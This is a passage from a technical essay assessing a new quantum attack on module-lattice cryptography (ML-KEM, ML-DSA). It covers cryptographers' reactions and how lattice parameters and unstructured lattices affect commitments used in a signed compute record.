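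The algorithm is nevertheless much slower than those attacks at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. According to 每日天使, it would also take billions of logical qubits, while Google's circuits for elliptic curves need at most 1,450. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree at 256, which hinders the new algorithm because the computation it needs grows steeply with rank.

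A rough calculation shows where the new algorithm could overtake the old ones. At degree 256, (log₂ *n*)² is 64, so a cost above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ means that poly(*k*) is at least 16 or so even at the smallest rank. Suppose that it is exactly 16, that older attacks take 2¹²⁸ steps at degree 256, and that their exponent doubles whenever the degree doubles:

| Degree | Older attacks | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
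| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

Under these generous assumptions, the new algorithm outperforms the other attack somewhere above degree 4,096, where both are infeasible. The risk is that the algorithm improves. If someone reduced the factor from 16 to 1, the work required at degree 256 would fall to 2⁶⁴, and doubling the degree would raise it only to 2⁸¹.

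### How cryptographers reacted

The first reactions were stronger than the later ones. Before the paper appeared, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that structured lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and he expected the field to fall back on unstructured ones. He recalled asking, when NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022, why anyone would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys. A later update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, adds that the computation required is also exponential in a power of the rank. The effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that dependence on rank.

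Anthropic told Reuters that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better ordinary attack on mainstream systems of either type. CIRG considers this failure meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. It is weaker evidence than a proof, but the system that found the module-lattice algorithm was presumably a capable attacker.

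CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon but still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the existing systems takes far fewer quantum resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics and make each scheme easy to replace. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. That is good advice for a web server, which can change algorithms next year, but an archived commitment keeps the parameters it had when the chip signed it.

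There are also new attacks that don't need a quantum computer. CIRG mentions "slightly subexponential" attacks on structured lattices, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, shows how such an attack might work when the secret consists of bits. The attack mainly divides the exponent by the square root of its logarithm. For an exponent of 10,000, that is a factor of less than 4 before constants, which are so large that the attack never overtakes existing ones at any realistic size. The derivation also extends to unstructured lattices, so avoiding structure may not avoid this line of attack.

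Some announced attacks turn out to be wrong. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a much faster quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices. fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* records that others soon refuted it. Anthropic's machine-checked proofs make a similar reversal unlikely.

### Ring sizes for commitments

Assessments of ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't directly apply to commitments. Ryan points out that the modulus, the size of the random errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack works. The reference fleet's commitments use a 48-bit modulus to leave room for sums, while ML-KEM uses 12 bits and ML-DSA uses 23. Someone would have to estimate separately how much computation the new algorithm would need for these parameters.

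The designer can choose the ring cautiously. The 2,048 secret numbers that keep a reading hidden can be grouped into two polynomials of degree 1,024, eight of degree 256 or 32 of degree 64. The commitment is 6,144 bytes in all three cases. Anthropic's algorithm works best against a high degree and a low rank, so degree 1,024 is the one to avoid. LaBRADOR and Greyhound already use degree 64, mainly for efficiency. The smallest ring roughly doubles the number of multiplications the chip has to do, but this hardly matters because the chip does them only once a day.

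Small rings are a hedge against the current version of the algorithm. They might offer little protection if someone removed its steep dependence on rank, and a record made in 2027 would have to withstand 20 years of such improvements. Unconditional hiding would keep the counts secret however much the algorithm improved.

### The cost of giving up structure

Unstructured lattices make encryption keys much larger. The public key of FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest ML-KEM. But a commitment hardly changes in size, because *t* still consists of 1,024 48-bit numbers and the usual security estimates for module lattices don't depend on their structure.

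Without polynomials, the table A is larger, and the public tables grow from about 55 kilobytes to nearly 13 megabytes, although a chip can regenerate them from a short seed instead of storing them. Because the entries of *r* are only −1, 0 and 1, calculating one commitment takes about two million additions and no multiplications, which might take a small security processor a fraction of a second. With unconditional hiding, the table grows to about 290 megabytes and the work to 48 million additions, which is still feasible for one reading a day.

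Range proofs grow more, because unstructured lattices offer few small challenges. If the verifier can choose only between 0 and 1, a cheater guesses right half the time, so the prover has to answer 128 times. Each answer contains about 3,100 numbers of roughly 4 bytes, so showing only that the opening is short takes 1.6 megabytes. Even if proving the bits made each proof ten times as large, all 24 quarterly proofs would fit in 400 megabytes.

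With unstructured lattices and unconditional hiding, the record's commitments would therefore take up about 1.7 terabytes, hardly more than with structured lattices. Cryptocurrencies and websites have good reason to keep the structure, because every kilobyte matters in those uses. A compute record needs few proofs and has plenty of storage, so there is no need to accept the risk that comes with structured lattices.

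Mistakes in little-studied schemes may be a more immediate danger than any attack on lattices. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published designs and found eight that failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a lattice commitment that its owner could open to any message. A lattice-based voting protocol failed to keep coerced voters' choices secret. In each case the flaw was in the construction, and the underlying mathematical problem remained hard.

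As a safeguard, the chip signs a hash of the opening together with the lattice commitment, so each reading's count stays fixed even if the commitment turns out not to bind. This adds little overhead and also works for Pedersen commitments.
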